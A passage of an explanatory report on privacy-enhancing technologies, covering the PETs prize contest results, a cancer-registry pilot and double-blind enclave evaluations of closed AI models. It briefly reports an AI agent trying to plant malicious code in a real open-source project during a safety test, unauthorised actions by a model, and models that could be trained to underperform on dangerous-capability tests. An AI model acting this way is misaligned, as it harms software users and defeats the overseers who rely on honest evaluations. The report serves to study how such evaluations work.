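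| PPMLHuskies | Second | 0.98 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.95 |
| ILLIDAN Lab | Third | 0.45 | 0.68, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Visa Research | Special recognition | 0.79 | 0.52, 0.51, 0.46 |

Scarlet Pets' run of the third set-up failed on the contest platform, so the team's last figure differs from the one on the public leaderboard. The team blames the failure on a technical fault.

Adding noise to the flags themselves is possible, but it greatly reduces accuracy. In *Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), a joint winner of the UK contest, each bank randomly changes some of its flags before sending them to a third party. The flags are labelled only with a random payment number, so the third party can't tell whose accounts they are. SWIFT and the third party then train the model together under encryption. SWIFT knows which payment each number belongs to, so the scheme depends on the two not colluding.

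Under the best simple rule that Abadi and colleagues tested, a bank reports the true flag with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, the bank would change 27% of its flags. If 10 accounts in 1,000 were suspicious, about 266 innocent ones would also be flagged, far outnumbering the suspicious ones. They chose ε = 10, at which the rule changes about one flag in 22,000. That keeps the data useful, but the noise then gives almost no protection, and privacy depends almost entirely on the third party's discretion.

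Starlit's AUPRC was between 0.47 and 0.65 depending on the training settings, which the team had not tuned for accuracy. Featurespace, a British fraud detection company, reports an average of 0.94, the highest in the UK contest, but it placed fourth. The judges clearly did not reward accuracy alone, so a buyer cannot tell from the rankings which system detects fraud most accurately.

### Infections: when sharing adds nothing

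A Carnegie Mellon University team called puffle won the US infection contest with a simpler design. Liu and Smith (2023), in *On privacy and personalization in federated learning*, explain that each region first builds a table with one row per person. The row contains the person's age, household size, activities and infection history, and similar facts about a fixed sample of their contacts and of their contacts' contacts. The region then trains a logistic regression, adding noise at every step. The regression turns a weighted sum of these facts into a probability of infection.

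Each region keeps its own model but shares its weights with a server, which averages them. During training, region k tries to minimise

loss on its own data + (λ/2) × ‖wₖ − w̄‖²

where wₖ stands for the region's weights and w̄ for the average. The number λ sets how strongly the average pulls on each region. At λ = 0 every region trains alone, and at a very high λ they all end up with nearly the same model. Averaging cancels out some of the noise that the regions have added, but cities and rural counties may need different models. In earlier experiments on other data, with a strict ε of 0.5, the team found that a λ in between beat both extremes.

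For the contest, the team used an ε above 500. At ε = 500, the factor e^ε has 218 digits, so the formal guarantee rules out nothing. Liu and Smith acknowledge this. They treated the noise as a practical defence against known attacks and left the red teams to test whether it worked. A meaningful guarantee is hard to get with this kind of data because a person with 30 contacts can appear in 30 other people's rows, so noise that hides one row does not hide that person.

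ETH Zurich's team reported that the infection systems had little practical value and did no better than more private models that each region trained alone. Liu and Smith's own research may explain why. They found that sharing helps more when there is more noise, because averaging removes some of it. With ε above 500 there is little noise to remove, so the regions may gain little from sharing.

The ETH finding is arguably more useful to a buyer than the attacks on the flags. A hospital considering federated learning can first train a model on its own records, at little cost and without sharing them. If the shared model is no better than this one, the hospital has no reason to accept even a small privacy risk.

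### Sound parts, badly assembled

Dekoninck and Dimitrov (2023) say in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* that the ETH team managed to "significantly compromise all the systems we evaluated". They were surprised how many designs were flawed because their builders had misunderstood the requirements or how the parties would interact. Some systems were fairly secure only because their predictions were close to random. Anthony Cardillo, a doctor who won second prize as a one-person red team, traced the source code line by line, looking for small mistakes. He called the underlying technologies "rock-solid" but saw a huge difference between claiming to use them and implementing them correctly.

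The attackers' claims also call for caution. Red teams earned up to 40 points out of 100 for how completely they broke a system, and ETH's team won $60,000. A non-disclosure agreement prevents its members from giving details, and the organisers decided not to release the attack results. However, a panel of judges assessed the attacks, and Scarlet Pets' own account of its system's leakage is consistent with the attackers' claims.

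A prize is weak evidence that a system withstood attack. All three finalists in the infection track won prizes, and the payments track had four finalists and four awards. NIST links to the winners' code, so buyers can inspect it, but they can't see what the attackers did to it. A detailed account of one failed system would be more useful to them than another list of winners. NIST's PETs Testbed, launched after the contest, would be a natural place to repeat the attacks and publish the reports.

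The data was artificial, which limited what even a good attack could reveal. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, SWIFT generated its payments from simple statistical distributions and gave them none of the statistical properties of real traffic, although NSF described the data as representative of real uses. The organisers promised better bank data for the second phase, but the patterns remained tidy. Scarlet Pets had designed a step to find which combinations of flags predict an anomaly, but did not need it because one Bloom filter captured all the rules. Real banks use different flags and interpret them differently. The team's AUPRC of 0.97 shows that its protections reduced accuracy only slightly on this data, but it is much weaker evidence of how many money launderers SWIFT would catch.

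The privacy tests were also artificial. A real attacker can combine a model's output with news reports, leaked databases or personal knowledge of a neighbour, none of which exist for invented people. The data also did not include a bank that cheats. Asif and colleagues assume that every party follows the protocol, and warn that a malicious bank could corrupt the model by sending a false filter.

Researchers are still using the contest data, so these limits apply to newer results too. In *HybridFL*, Khan, ten Thij and colleagues (2026) tested another way to train a model across SWIFT and the banks, and judged it mainly by AUPRC. DrivenData's *U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* also offers the infection data for further work.

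### A pilot with cancer registries

The contest teams needed only a light data agreement, but approval is often the slowest part of a project with real patients. A later UK–US pilot on childhood cancer had to deal with approval. Childhood cancers are rare, so one country may have too few cases to answer a research question, but registries can't easily send children's records abroad.

In the pilot, each registry kept its records and ran the researchers' query on them locally, producing totals such as the number of children in each combination of age group and diagnosis. An enclave combined the totals from the two countries. Differential privacy noise was added to the results at ε = 1 for each cell of the table, and any result under 5 was hidden.

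This design is more modest than the contest entries and probably safer. The enclave received totals, so someone who broke into it with the physical attacks described earlier would get each registry's counts rather than a child's medical history. There was also no trained model for an attacker to probe.

As with the hospitals' rare complication, noise at ε = 1 distorts small counts the most. A true count of 6 might disappear from the table or appear as 9. The registries reveal nothing extra by hiding small results after adding noise, but if they use the true counts to decide which results to hide, a single child's record can determine whether a cell appears, and the privacy guarantee no longer holds.

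A more serious question is whether the pilot limited the total privacy loss from repeated queries. Setting ε = 1 per cell does not do this. If each child falls into exactly one cell of a table, ε for the whole table is also 1, but every further table about the same children adds another 1 to the total. The registries would therefore have to keep a running total and refuse further queries once it reached an agreed limit. Anyone who wants to copy the pilot should ask what that limit was and who had the power to enforce it.

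The clearest gain was in approval time, which was about two months instead of more than a year. This was a single pilot backed by two governments, so approval may have been easier than it would be for an ordinary research project. Still, saving that much time could determine whether a study happens at all. The faster approval is also relevant to a complaint in most of the policy reports that organisations did not know whether these tools were legally acceptable.

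Doctors still need to know whether the noisy answers are good enough to use, which faster approval does not show. This makes the research results promised for 2026 important, especially if they include a comparison of the noisy tables with exact counts that each registry can check privately against its own records.

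## Testing a closed AI model without sharing the model or the questions

An outside test of a company's AI model requires the model and the test questions to be on the same machine. Suppose an evaluator has written 500 questions to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the evaluator sends them through the developer's usual interface, the developer can read and keep all 500. Some may end up in the next model's training data, either deliberately or through a carelessly stored log, and that model will then do well because it was trained on them. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to keep logs, but the evaluator has no way to check.

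The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy can run the model for free and strip out its safeguards, so developers almost never agree. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

### Structured access and structured transparency

Toby Shevlane proposed structured access in 2022 as an alternative to publishing a model's weights. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets outsiders use or study it through channels the developer controls, such as an interface that blocks certain requests and limits how many each user can make. The main aim is to prevent misuse and copying.

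Structured transparency, a framework from a 2020 paper by Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues, applies to information in general. The parties decide who should learn what, then choose technologies that reveal only that information. The framework covers input and output privacy, ways to verify a computation's inputs and outputs, and rules about who may change the arrangement.

An ordinary chatbot interface already provides structured access, but the developer can see every question. Structured transparency would protect the evaluator's questions as well as the developer's model, and would give the evaluator evidence that the questions went to the right model.

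### The double-blind procedure

A double-blind evaluation is a test in which the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test questions. Both send their secrets to an enclave, which runs the test. Trask and colleagues used PySyft, open-source software from a nonprofit called OpenMined, and their procedure comes down to eight steps:

1. Each side can provide a mock version of what it will bring, such as a toy model or invented questions in the right format. The other side uses it to write and try out its code.
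2. One side starts the enclave, and both check its attestation report. The side that starts it can also switch it off, but has no other privilege.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code. The encrypted connections end inside the enclave.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, in which some passages may be blacked out.
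5. Both sides approve the computation.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model.
7. It releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them.
8. It shuts down and deletes everything else.

A developer may black out passages of its code to avoid revealing how its model is built, but an evaluator can't safely approve hidden code that might copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues rely on the fact that even a secret design consists of ordinary operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. They list operations that cannot send data anywhere, and software confirms that the hidden passages use nothing else. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, even without knowing what it does.

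The two sides also need to think about who gets the results. A developer that receives the model's answers can guess many of the questions. For example, an answer listing the symptoms of anthrax reveals most of the question. A developer that receives only a score learns much less about the test but can't see what to fix.

The procedure suits fixed lists of questions better than tests of AI agents, which may need internet access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access, and one tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. An enclave that gave a model such access could not guarantee that the questions stayed inside.

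### Two trials

OpenMined first tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The trial used only public material, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest working out and approving what the enclave would do.

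Even the 28 minutes understates the human work, because it leaves out setting up servers and changing firewall rules. There is also no figure for how long each organisation took to approve its own participation, although the team had named this as something to measure. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial couldn't show whether either side would trust the enclave with anything it would mind losing.

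The two pilots that Google announced on 27 August 2026 did use real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI's questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI's staff themselves decrypted and judged the answers to these questions. Singapore's institute brought its own questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

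| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI; Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret weights |
| Questions | Five rows of public data | Unpublished prompts |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia services | Google services |
| Code that ran the model | Open to both sides | Partly closed to the evaluator |

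### How far the 2026 claim holds

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write on Google's behalf that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. The claim about the weights is easy to accept because they never left Google's own cloud, but the technical paper shows that the claim about the questions is weaker.

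The paper requires that anyone can rebuild the enclave's software and that each party checks the attestation report itself, but the pilot fell short of both requirements. The operating system's source code is public and outsiders have validated the process that builds it, but each build uses a private signing key, so nobody without the key can reproduce it exactly. Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report.

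Part of Google's own code also stayed closed, because running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the list of safe operations. AVERI accepted this limit. Google's model server exchanged data with the other software through a local channel on the same machine, so it did not need a network connection. But this doesn't prove that the closed code, which handled the questions in readable form, could not open a network connection.

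These gaps matter more because AVERI was hiding its questions from Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud, vouched for the enclave and had physical access to the machine. The argument that a cloud provider would need the chip maker's help to see the data is more reassuring when the customer is hiding the data from someone other than the provider.

None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions. The pilot made an accidental leak much less likely, because the questions no longer passed through systems that might log them, and accidents are probably more common than cheating. It gave much less protection against a developer determined to cheat. Using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did, would help, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with Gemini's weights.

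The claim to be first also rests only on the kind of model tested, because MLCommons had already helped to test encrypted medical imaging models in a Google enclave. "Frontier class" is a generous description of Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025 that ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step, but according to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal something about the model. The overhead of under 5% quoted in the 2026 paper is a 2023 figure from Nvidia, not a measurement from the pilot.

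Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical paper for the findings, but that paper gives no scores. Readers can't tell how often Gemini produced a harmful answer, or whether secret questions gave a different result from published ones. That possible difference is the reason for keeping questions secret, and MLCommons could test for it by giving the same model published questions of similar difficulty. If the model did clearly better on those, a likely explanation would be that it had seen them in training.

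### Whether it is the model the public uses

Trask and colleagues describe no check that would reveal whether a developer had uploaded an unusually cautious version of its model for the test while selling a different one. Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but not the model weights, which the developer uploads afterwards as data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions protection against swapped models only as a possible feature of future versions of OpenMined's software.

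To show that the tested model is the one the public uses, the enclave could compute a fingerprint of the weights and include it in a signed report. The public service would also have to run in enclaves and report the same fingerprint, which would be hard for a company that serves millions of users and updates its models often. A simpler check is to ask both models the same harmless questions, with random variation switched off, and compare the answers. This would detect an obviously different model, but not one altered only in how it handles dangerous requests.

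Even systems with identical weights can behave differently. Ticong notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, but that Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that Fable, the generally available version, blocks. A test of one could therefore mislead readers about the other, so the report would also have to cover the filters and standing instructions around the model.

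Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from entering many versions and publishing the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which one leading lab tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the top scorer. An evaluator can prevent this with an ordinary rule that it will publish every result, if the developer accepts the rule before the first test.

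### Searching training data and verifying training

Some questions about a model are easier to answer from its training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to show how an outsider could search such data without seeing it. The data consisted of more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web pages, with some biology texts from the UK institute. The evaluator wrote a keyword search using mock data and submitted the code. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents and released only a summary of the results.

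The search found 79% of the relevant documents for "subtilis", a harmless soil bacterium that stood in for a dangerous one. For "influenza" it found 57%, and only about a fifth of the documents it returned were relevant. Results like these are good enough to establish that a topic is present, but are much weaker evidence that it is absent. An evaluator who can't see the data also can't easily tell what a search has missed, so EleutherAI recommends first measuring the search's accuracy on other data. The project also didn't solve how to prove that the developer ran the search on the data it had promised, so a developer could remove embarrassing documents beforehand.

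Verifying how a developer trained a model may require new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The second processor could sign a statement of how much calculation the chip had done for a training run. By combining statements from thousands of chips, a developer or a government could prove that the run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the exact total. The device would erase its signing key if anyone tried to open the case, which is meant to defeat the kind of physical attack that works on today's enclaves.

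The same devices could restrict a model to approved machines with particular safeguards, which would help to ensure that the model in use is the one that was tested. Petrie and colleagues have agreements between rival states in mind, so the case would have to withstand a government's attempts to open it. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. They also warn that a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and that detecting this while preserving privacy is very difficult.

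### Getting the developer to agree

All these methods need the developer's cooperation. Beers and Toner point out that OpenMined's system has so far let owners reject any research question, and better encryption would not change that. They also argue that owners can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. That argument is premature for the largest models, because nobody has yet tested them this way.

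A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to tell why a test did not happen. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before the model's launch on 1 September. Kelly (2026) relays the report in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and says this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

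Anthropic does not appear to have given a reason. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes the company's launch announcement, which said that only "a set of US organisations" had access and that it was working with the US government to include others. This explains little, because Ticong reports that the UK institute tested the previous version, Mythos 5, even though that version had also gone only to selected US organisations. Those tests may have contributed to the change, though Anthropic has not publicly connected the two. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that the institute recorded, and Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests.

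Another possibility is that Washington objected. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a *Politico* report of 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. An official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". However, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to models launched on 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. The UK institute had also tested OpenAI's Astra at the beginning of the month, according to Jones. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

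A double-blind evaluation would probably not have resolved this. The White House wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners got access to the models, and an enclave hides a model's weights from the evaluator but still reveals what the model can do. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop, and cite a US bill that would require social media companies to open internal data to researchers with NSF-vetted projects. The UK could make testing a condition of selling AI models in Britain, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there.
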